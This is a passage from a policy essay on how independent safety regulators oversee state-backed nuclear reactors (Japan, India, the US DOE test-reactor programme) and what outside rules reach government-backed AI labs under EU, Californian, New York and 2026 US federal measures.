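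Most of the staff at Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) came from its predecessor, because few other people in the country knew how to inspect a reactor. The law therefore restricted them from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, so that inspectors would not worry about offending a future employer. In 2014 the NRA also absorbed a separate organisation of technical experts. A new regulator can keep experienced staff and still change some of their incentives, though their habits may take longer to change.

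The NRA soon confronted a state operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. This government research body ran Monju, a prototype fast breeder reactor that had barely operated since a sodium leak and fire in 1995. In 2012 the agency was found to have failed to inspect thousands of components on time. The NRA barred it from preparing to restart the reactor in May 2013. In November 2015, after further failings, the NRA advised the science minister to find another operator or fundamentally reconsider the project. No suitable operator came forward, and the government decided in December 2016 to close Monju.

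That took courage, since successive governments had spent about a trillion yen on the reactor. But Monju was also easy to stop, because it supplied no electricity that anyone relied on and would have been expensive to restart. Ministers made the final decision, and they kept the wider policy of developing fast reactors.

TEPCO was a harder test because the government had taken majority control of the company in 2012 to keep it solvent and wanted it to earn money towards the cost of Fukushima. The company's best prospect was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant on the Sea of Japan. In 2017 the NRA approved the safety design of two of its reactors. It then emerged that an employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card and that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order. In April 2021 the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which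 made a restart impossible. It lifted the order in December 2023.

The order stayed in force for 32 months, even though the state controlled the company and badly wanted it to make a profit. But all seven reactors were already idle, so the NRA was prolonging a shutdown rather than cutting off existing power supply. The plant also needed the consent of local politicians before it could operate again. One of the reactors restarted in January 2026.

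In 2023 parliament also narrowed the NRA's powers by moving the limit on how long a reactor may operate from the law the NRA enforces to one the industry ministry enforces. One of the NRA's five commissioners voted against the change, though the NRA still has to approve the safety of ageing reactors. A government that wants more from its reactors can take a decision away from the regulator while leaving it independent.

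### India's new law

India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board had a weaker legal position than any of these bodies. The government created it by executive order in 1983, and it reported to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's chairman also runs the Department of Atomic Energy, which owns the company that operates India's nuclear power stations. When the national auditor criticised the board's subordinate status in 2012, a bill to replace the board with an independent authority had already stalled in parliament. The bill later lapsed.

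In December 2025, parliament passed a law that opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the board a statutory basis. The government can no longer abolish or reshape the board by executive order alone. Private investors have their own reasons to want this protection, because they would compete with a state company whose owner had overseen the regulator.

A statute can give the board the power to stop work, but the board also needs a budget that the department can't cut and enough inspectors of its own to challenge an operator's calculations. Finding those inspectors will be difficult, because most of India's experienced nuclear engineers have worked for the department or its companies. HSE had a smaller version of this problem with vets, but it could recruit from a large profession. If the board relies on the department's experts to review the department's reactors, its new status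 will make little difference to what inspectors find.

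## Can state sponsorship take private reactors out of external licensing?

Britain and Japan moved safety oversight away from the ministries that sponsored the work, but since 2025 the United States has allowed the reverse for some private reactor developers. A company that signs a contract with the Department of Energy can build and run a test reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although it still needs one for a commercial plant.

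### The legal route

The Atomic Energy Act requires an NRC licence for commercial civilian reactors but allows two other routes, according to *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. DOE may authorise a reactor "under contract with and for the account of" the department, unless the reactor is part of an electric utility system run for industrial or commercial purposes. The military may acquire reactors for "military purposes", and these might include selling a limited amount of electricity off the base.

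The US Department of Energy (DOE) had long used its authority for a handful of reactors on government land. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to start a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories (Federal Register, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy*, 2025). The Secretary had to approve at least three reactors, with the goal that each would reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence.

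One obstacle was the 1974 law that split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which gives NRC authority even over DOE reactors meant to demonstrate "suitability for commercial application". Trump responded by finding that the new reactors were for research, to establish whether the technology works at all, so they could stay under DOE as long as the department had enough control over them and they produced no commercial electricity.

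That finding is easier to defend for some reactors than for others. Many of the designs had never run, so a first test would do little to prove that anyone should buy one. But Last Energy says its Texas pilot has the same full-scale core as its commercial plant and will let it validate "commercial-ready performance", according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). DOE describes the programme as a way to fast-track commercial licensing. A test can be both research and a commercial demonstration, and the 1974 law has no obvious exception for such a test.

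DOE chose 11 projects from ten companies on 12 August 2025. Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* lists Aalo Atomics, Antares Nuclear, Radiant Industries, Valar Atomics and two projects from Oklo among them. Each company pays to design, build, run and dismantle its own reactor. "For the account of" is an odd description of this arrangement, since it normally suggests that the department is the customer. Michael Goff, a senior DOE official, told the industry that the programme was "not a funding opportunity", according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). DOE's main offer was a faster route to approval. A successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, has since opened this route to more projects.

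The military's authority could keep private reactors outside NRC licensing for longer. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate small reactors at its bases under its Janus programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The reactors are meant to be working power plants, so a company might run one for years without an NRC licence.

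### How DOE authorises a reactor

The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) sets out the steps:

| Step | What the company provides | What DOE does |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Proposed terms on the site, fuel, waste, liabilities and safety rules | Negotiates and signs |
| Nuclear safety design agreement | Design rules, a method for analysing accidents and an estimate of the worst likely dose | Approves the agreement |
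| Preliminary safety analysis | A safety case for a design that is about half finished | Approves the analysis |
| Final safety analysis | A safety case for the reactor as built, with operating limits | Approves the analysis |
| Readiness review | A finished plant, procedures and trained staff | Sends a review team, then decides on startup |
| Staged startup | Tests that begin with the least hazardous | Joins the group overseeing the tests and clears the hold points |

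This is much like ONR's system of safety cases and hold points in form. The company can't load a significant amount of nuclear material until it has passed the readiness review and DOE has approved startup. However, the company can start construction as early as the law permits and can propose alternatives to most of DOE's requirements. DOE's reviewers aim to approve each safety document, or return significant comments, within 45 days.

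Rules written for large water-cooled reactors may make little sense for a small one with a different coolant, so negotiating the requirements isn't necessarily lax. The greater problem is that the people on DOE's side of the negotiation also have an interest in getting the reactors built. The official who approves the safety analysis works in the Office of Nuclear Energy, which is also responsible for developing nuclear power. The Energy Secretary personally approves the startup of each new reactor. DOE's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Offsite Nuclear Facilities* commits the department both to adequate protection of the public and to the 4 July goal. The Secretary therefore had the same conflict of interest as a minister who hears about a doubtful weld in a promised reactor.

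Each company also gets help from a "Concierge Team", whose members report directly to the Secretary. DOE told NPR that being on the team gives no one authority over the safety reviewers. But under the offsite policy, the team decides whether a company may depart from the standard, with the agreement of either the safety approver or the head of the local field office. Read literally, the policy means the team could approve a departure without the safety approver's consent, which makes DOE's assurance less convincing.

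The readiness review normally takes three weeks, with one week for documents, one on site and one for the report. Before startup, the company must fix the problems the review team classes as urgent, and team members who disagree with the report can add a minority opinion. These are useful protections, but under the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), DOE's independent assessment office reviews a startup only if the Secretary or the head of the nuclear energy office asks it to. In 2008, GAO criticised DOE for a similar weakness.

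NRC has some involvement in the process. By January 2026, about a dozen of its experts were on loan to DOE, working with around 30 of the department's own. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, NRC experts with an unresolved concern must use DOE's dispute procedure, not NRC's. They can raise the concern again if the company later applies for an NRC licence.

### What the reactors have done

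The programme was fast. Five privately developed reactors reached criticality through the pilot and its successor within a year of the first selections, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026):

| Reactor | Location | Criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Valar Ward 250 | Utah | 18 June |
| Deployable Energy Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
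| Aalo-X test reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Oklo Groves-1 | Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

DOE counted the first four reactors towards the July goal and said it had beaten its target. But the goal in Trump's order was three reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's clearly qualified by the deadline.

Most of the tests ran at zero or low power. In a zero-power test, the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Engineers can check whether they predicted the core's behaviour correctly and whether the controls work, but they learn little about whether the cooling system can remove the heat produced at full power or the heat that the fuel keeps producing after shutdown. KIOS's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reported that Valar's reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat, far less than the output of Last Energy's planned commercial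 plant, which would generate 20 megawatts of electricity.

DOE's standard lists four basic safety functions: confining radioactive material, controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and shielding people from radiation. A zero-power test mainly checks control of the chain reaction, so DOE overstated the result when it announced that the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Low power does make the test itself much safer, because the fuel builds up only small amounts of the radioactive products that would make an accident dangerous.

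As at Pirbright, a clean record would be weak evidence about the risk of serious accidents. Suppose each reactor had a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. At that rate, America's 96 power reactors would have about one a year in total, but five reactors running for six months each would have about a 97.5% chance of having none.

More informative tests are coming. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. Oklo announced in November that DOE had cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operation, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026). In late October DOE approved Radiant's final safety analysis, the first in the industry to cover full power. By 19 November Radiant was undergoing its readiness review.

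### The rewritten safety orders

DOE also changed the rules it uses to judge these reactors. In January 2026 NPR revealed that the department had rewritten more than a dozen internal safety orders and shared them with the companies in the programme, but not with the public. NPR calculated that DOE had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
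|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages in all | One order of 23 pages |
| Radiation doses | As low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit | Principle removed |
| Critical safety systems | A designated engineer for each | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges to public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Discharges that could affect water supplies | Best available technology | Requirement removed |

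DOE also raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. It told NPR that it had removed only unnecessary burdens and that the changes would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety". It said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to design the new system, but the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers. A DOE contract in Idaho also lists several of the new orders as effective from October 2025, so some were in force months before the public could read them.

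Page count is a crude measure, because a shorter rule can be just as strict. Some of the cuts also have serious defenders. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle was worth reconsidering, since regulators have sometimes applied it beyond what is reasonable. The change from "prohibited" to "should be avoided" is harder to explain as simplification. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, warned that it might lead companies to break the Clean Water Act, which still applies regardless of DOE's orders.

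Huff mainly criticised the secrecy. DOE must publish proposed changes to federal regulations and invite comments, but it can legally rewrite its orders without doing either. So the companies could comment on the rules while people near the reactors didn't know the rules existed. DOE had put the orders online by February 2026 and told NPR about them in response to a freedom of information request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

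At least one of the changes has since spread beyond the reactor programme. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) required readiness reviews for all three of the department's main hazard categories. The orders for the new reactors left out category 3, the lowest. The department-wide replacement, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), also leaves out category 3 and applies to the nuclear weapons agency as well.

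### From a DOE test to an NRC licence

A company that wants to sell its reactor commercially has to return to NRC, but a rule that NRC finalised on 22 October 2026 makes this easier by letting applicants use analyses and test data from reactors that DOE or the military has authorised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* (2026) proposed the rule in April as a third way for applicants to show that a new design's safety features work.

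The applicant has to explain how the earlier work meets NRC's requirements and identify any differences in the design, site or hazards that could affect safety. NRC then decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough and whether to license the commercial plant. After critics objected that the proposal might lower standards, NRC added a subsection confirming that the rule would not do so. It also stated that the rule does not allow it to "forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

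That promise is in tension with the order behind the rule. In a second order of May 2025, Trump told NRC to concentrate solely on new risks and not to revisit those that DOE or the military had already addressed. NRC accordingly said in its April proposal that it did not expect to duplicate earlier technical reviews. If NRC staff check DOE's calculations and find them sound, relying on them saves time with little drawback. If they accept the calculations because DOE has already checked them, the department that promotes a commercial reactor will have done part of the reactor's safety review.

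Much therefore depends on how NRC treats a zero-power test. Such a test can support an applicant's predictions about the chain reaction, but NRC would need other evidence that the plant can cool itself after an accident. The final rule does not prevent NRC from asking for that evidence.

It is less certain that NRC has the staff to examine the answers. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people, and the White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. In November NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission overrode the same committee's reservations in 1956. Trump had already dismissed NRC's former chairman, Christopher Hanson, in 2025, so the remaining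 commissioners have the same reason to be cautious as Linda Keen's successors in Canada.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the new route is a shortcut. He wants the agency to review a first-of-a-kind design in about 18 months and a repeat design in 12. NuScale, which develops small reactors, waited almost 42 months for its design review.

### Prototypes and promoters

Supporters of the programme have a good engineering argument. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* points out that nuclear companies have often gone almost directly from paper designs to full-scale plants, so they discovered their mistakes when they were most expensive. A small prototype lets companies find a faulty pump or a bad prediction early. It can also improve safety, because the NRC can later examine measurements from a real machine and not just a computer model.

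The October rule may weaken this benefit. Orrick advises developers to limit design changes after DOE authorises a reactor, because they will have to justify each important difference to NRC. If a company learned from its prototype that it should redesign the cooling system, it would lose some of the advantage of having built the prototype.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the programme, called the race to criticality "essentially an exercise in public relations" and said that it was taking the country "back to the 1950s". The comparison is partly fair, because DOE, like the old Atomic Energy Commission, both promotes the reactors in its programme and judges their safety. But the Commission also licensed commercial power stations, which DOE cannot do, and DOE's first test reactors contain far less radioactive material than those stations.

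The case for prototypes supports building small reactors before large ones, but not letting the department that set the deadline also decide whether they are safe, especially as NRC already licenses research reactors at universities. DOE's supporters can reply that NRC would have taken much longer, which is probably true given its past record. That argument is strongest for a brief test at zero power, where a reviewer's mistake would probably do little harm. It is weaker for Radiant's reactor, which the company plans to run for the equivalent of 60 days at full power.

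## Which outside safety rules reach government-backed AI labs?

No US federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model, so an AI developer, unlike a reactor company, does not need a government contract to avoid outside licensing. The outside rules that exist come mostly from the European Union and a few American states. They usually apply to companies regardless of who owns them, but they have large gaps for laboratories that are part of a government.

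### How governments back AI labs

Some governments build AI in their own laboratories. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. Under it, the US Department of Energy (DOE) is combining the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform and developing specialised models on it. DOE owns the laboratories and also sets the rules for the work, so it largely regulates itself. The White House budget office tells agencies how to manage high-risk uses of AI, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive those requirements, and they don't cover national security systems.

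Some governments own AI companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund controls Humain, which builds data centres and Arabic language models. Humain's main model, ALLaM, began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which also writes the country's AI guidelines. In China, state-owned China Telecom trains its own large models, although some of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, are private.

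China regulates both kinds of company. Under rules in force since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China can require a security assessment before a company offers generative AI to the public, and it can suspend the service. The agency doesn't run China Telecom, but both answer to the same party leadership, so it is an outside regulator only in a limited sense. Its rules mainly concern content and data, and they exempt models that a company or research institute doesn't offer to the public.

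A government can also support a private lab by buying its products or lending it computing power. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That gave it some influence, which it used to loosen restrictions. Anthropic wanted safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down in March 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which could limit its work for federal agencies, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. A public contract is a poor substitute for a regulator because the customer may want either a safer product or a less restricted one.

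### When the government is a shareholder

By July 2026, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, which raised concerns about a regulatory conflict of interest (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The stake remains a proposal. Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

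Trump's model is the Intel deal, in which the government invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, almost eight times the Intel investment. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper. An Intel-style deal would therefore give the government a reason to avoid such an order, without giving it any say over safety inside the company.

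By late 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". He was worried mainly about competition, but the comparison also applies to safety. An official who had announced a stake in OpenAI as a success would find it awkward to halt the company's main product. A supporter of the OpenAI plan could reasonably reply that $70 billion is small beside the federal budget and that the public ought to share in the profits from AI, but ministers have defended much smaller investments.

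India may face a similar conflict over Sarvam AI, a private Bengaluru company in which the government reportedly plans to take a minority stake. India's electronics ministry chose Sarvam in 2025 to build a national language model and arranged subsidised chips for it. The same ministry published India's AI governance guidelines, which rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. The ministry would therefore be judging the safety of a model it had commissioned, even if the government never bought a stake.

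Foreign states hold stakes too. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX and other funds from the United Arab Emirates were discussing a further investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). That would buy about 0.7% of the company. A holding of this size doesn't change which AI safety laws apply to a lab.

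### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly covers state developers. Article 3 defines a provider as a person, company or "public authority, agency or other body" that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, even for free. A ministry that releases a chatbot model therefore has the same basic duties as a firm. The Act also applies to foreign providers, so Humain or China Telecom would have to comply before offering a model in Europe.

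The heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on computing power, which suits a lab that has a large public budget and no sales. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

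*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. In 2025, Swiss public universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Its *C* is therefore about 6.3 × 10^24, a little under the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on the same text, would exceed it.

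Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exemption therefore depends on the system's purpose, not its owner, unlike Crown immunity in Britain. A private contractor's targeting system is exempt if only an army uses it, but a defence ministry's system is not exempt if the ministry also offers it to hospitals.

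The EU AI Act's research exemption may matter more for a state lab than for a private one. The Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, or to models built solely for scientific research. A private lab eventually has to sell something, so its models usually come under the Act. A government lab could train a model far above the threshold for systemic risk, use it only for its own research for years, and probably never owe the duties that apply to such models.

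Under Article 99, each member state decides how far its authorities can fine its own public bodies. Under Article 100, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions, but only up to €1.5 million. General-purpose models come under Article 101, which has no exception for public bodies and which the European Commission has been able to use since August 2026. The maximum fine is

*F* = max(€15 million, 3% × *T*)

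where *T* is the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while a state lab with no turnover could face at most €15 million. At least the money would leave the national treasury, unlike a fine that a government pays to itself. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. For a well-funded state lab, losing access to European users would probably be the greater threat.

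### The $500 million test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A national laboratory could soon train such a model. The Department of Energy has announced a machine, Solstice, for Argonne National Laboratory, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, Solstice would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

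However, most of the Act's duties and all of its fines apply only to a "large" developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer must still report serious safety incidents and publish some information when it releases a model, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do either.

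Suppose a government lends a lab $2 billion worth of computing power, and the lab earns $20 million from customers (both figures are invented). The lab's models could be as dangerous as any large company's, but the lab would fall well below the threshold on the ordinary meaning of revenue. If the government gave the lab cash instead, the result would be less certain, because the Act doesn't say whether a grant counts as revenue.

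The rule on affiliates would make some state-owned companies count as large developers. An affiliate is a person or organisation that controls the developer or is controlled by the same owner. The Saudi fund behind Humain controls businesses with far more than $500 million in revenue, so Humain would probably count as large if it trained a big enough model and California had jurisdiction over it. A small grant-funded lab has no such affiliates. A 5% federal stake in OpenAI wouldn't give the government control, and OpenAI exceeds the threshold on its own.

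The Act also might not cover a laboratory inside the federal government, because it defines a developer as a "person". American courts usually presume that this word excludes the government unless lawmakers clearly meant to include it. DOE itself would probably be exempt, but the organisation that runs a laboratory for it might not be. This again raises the question of whether the department or its contractor is the operator, which NRC and DOE couldn't settle at Berkeley in the 1990s. The California Act also omits risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

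New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with higher fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer by its spending on computing power. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced this with California's revenue test. The change protects start-ups, a sensible aim, but spending would have been a better measure for a publicly funded lab.

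The Trump administration opposes state AI laws of this kind. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), it directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers have to obey these laws unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

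### What states may ask of federal contractors

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. The Supreme Court has long held that states therefore can't regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or its contractors, unless Congress clearly consents. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court applied this rule to Hanford, the DOE site in Washington State that made plutonium for nuclear weapons.

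Private contractors employ most of the people cleaning up Hanford. In 2018 the state made it easier for these workers to claim compensation. If a worker developed one of a list of illnesses, including many cancers, the law presumed that work at Hanford had caused it unless the employer proved otherwise. But the law covered only people who worked there for the federal government, directly or through a contractor. The federal government, which ultimately pays most of the claims, sued.

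Washington State argued that Congress had consented to its law, because a federal statute lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land. In June 2022 the Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Breyer wrote for the Court that Congress had agreed to generally applicable state laws but had not clearly agreed to one that singled out federal work. By then the state had passed a replacement that covered radioactive waste sites in general.

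The ruling does not prevent states from passing AI laws that treat all large developers alike. California can probably require OpenAI to publish a safety plan even though the Pentagon is a customer and may pay part of the cost. The state probably couldn't impose a special duty on labs with Pentagon contracts, even if it had good reasons to worry about secret military work.

A law that treats everyone alike may still be invalid if it lets a state control federal operations. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about the Portsmouth enrichment plant, the Supreme Court noted that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned plant doing federal work, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorises it. So California probably couldn't forbid the contractor at Lawrence Livermore from running a model that DOE had ordered. It is less clear whether California could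 require the contractor to publish a safety plan, and no court has applied this principle to AI.

California avoided part of the dispute by stating that its Act doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This is a sensible way to avoid lawsuits, but an agency could use a secrecy clause to free a developer from a duty to publish.

A small federal stake wouldn't turn a company into part of the government. In 1995, the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as a government body for constitutional purposes because the government had created it by law and appointed most of its directors. A 5% shareholder with no board seat has far less control.

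The table shows the main rules that somebody can enforce against each type of lab.

| Type of lab | What covers it | Who enforces it | Main penalty | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside government (US national laboratories) | Federal guidance on agencies' use of AI | DOE itself, with oversight from the White House budget office | None from an outside regulator | National security systems; most direct state regulation |
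| State-owned company (Humain, China Telecom) | China's rules for services there; the EU Act for models offered in Europe | Cyberspace Administration; European Commission | Suspension in China; up to €15m or 3% of turnover in the EU | Models not offered to the public |
| Minority stake (Sarvam; OpenAI if the US deal happens) | The same laws as any other company | European Commission; state attorneys general | EU fines as above; up to $1m per violation in California | None because of the stake |
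| Dependent on public contracts or computing power | The same laws, plus the contract | The same bodies, plus the agency as customer | The same fines, plus loss of the contract | Exclusively military systems in the EU; California duties that conflict with a federal contract |

### What Washington can require

None of the enforceable AI safety rules in the table comes from the US Congress. In 2026 the White House tried to fill the gap with a voluntary review, an export order, an agreement with six companies and a task force.

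Officials had compared the plan for reviewing AI models to the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of a draft order in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it. He signed a similar order on 2 June. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing.

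The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order gives reviewers no power to delay the release, even if they find something alarming. It also defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, so a model whose only danger was that it could help someone design a pathogen wouldn't qualify. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* later reported that the framework was complete.

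The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. A law-firm briefing, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), said companies might feel obliged to join anyway, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

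Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also stop a release through export controls. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) noted that this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

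Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The company had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, but this cooperation did not protect it from a sudden ban.

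Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. The Commerce Secretary wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

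The directive didn't legally contradict the June order. The order states only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, and it leaves other legal powers in place. Export controls are among the strongest of these, since a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. But they are a crude way to regulate safety. A British improvement notice sets out what the operator did wrong, how to correct it and by when, and the operator can appeal. Anthropic says it received no such explanation, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review. Export controls also regulate foreigners' access rather than the danger itself. They would affect a national laboratory mainly through its foreign researchers, and the Commerce Department would have to act against another department under the same president.

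On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but no government laboratories, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief*).

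The promises became more specific when officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process to keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. These steps are useful, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who can't stop a release. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business claims, so it might be able to act if a company falsely claimed in public to have kept a promise, but it has no such power over a federal laboratory.

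On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its charter covers how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents, so the force isn't a new regulator. Its main task is to keep the United States in the lead on AI, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

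| Federal action in 2026 | Status | What can happen to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk label for Anthropic (March) | Use of buying power | Loss of federal work |
| Pre-release review (June) | Voluntary | Nothing under the order, though officials may be less friendly |
| Export directive to Anthropic (12 to 30 June) | Legal duty | Fines and, for wilful violations, prison |
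| White House accord (September) | Promise | Bad publicity |
| Super Intelligence Force (October) | Coordination and advice | Nothing on its own authority |
| Stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic | Proposal | Political pressure at most |

The accord could become compulsory. When the companies signed it, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Members of both parties in Congress also support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk-management framework. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Unlike the states, Congress can impose duties on DOE's own laboratories. Such a law would have to name them clearly,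 since a bill written only for companies would leave the Genesis Mission under DOE's own rules.

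## How could a government-backed AI lab be regulated from outside?

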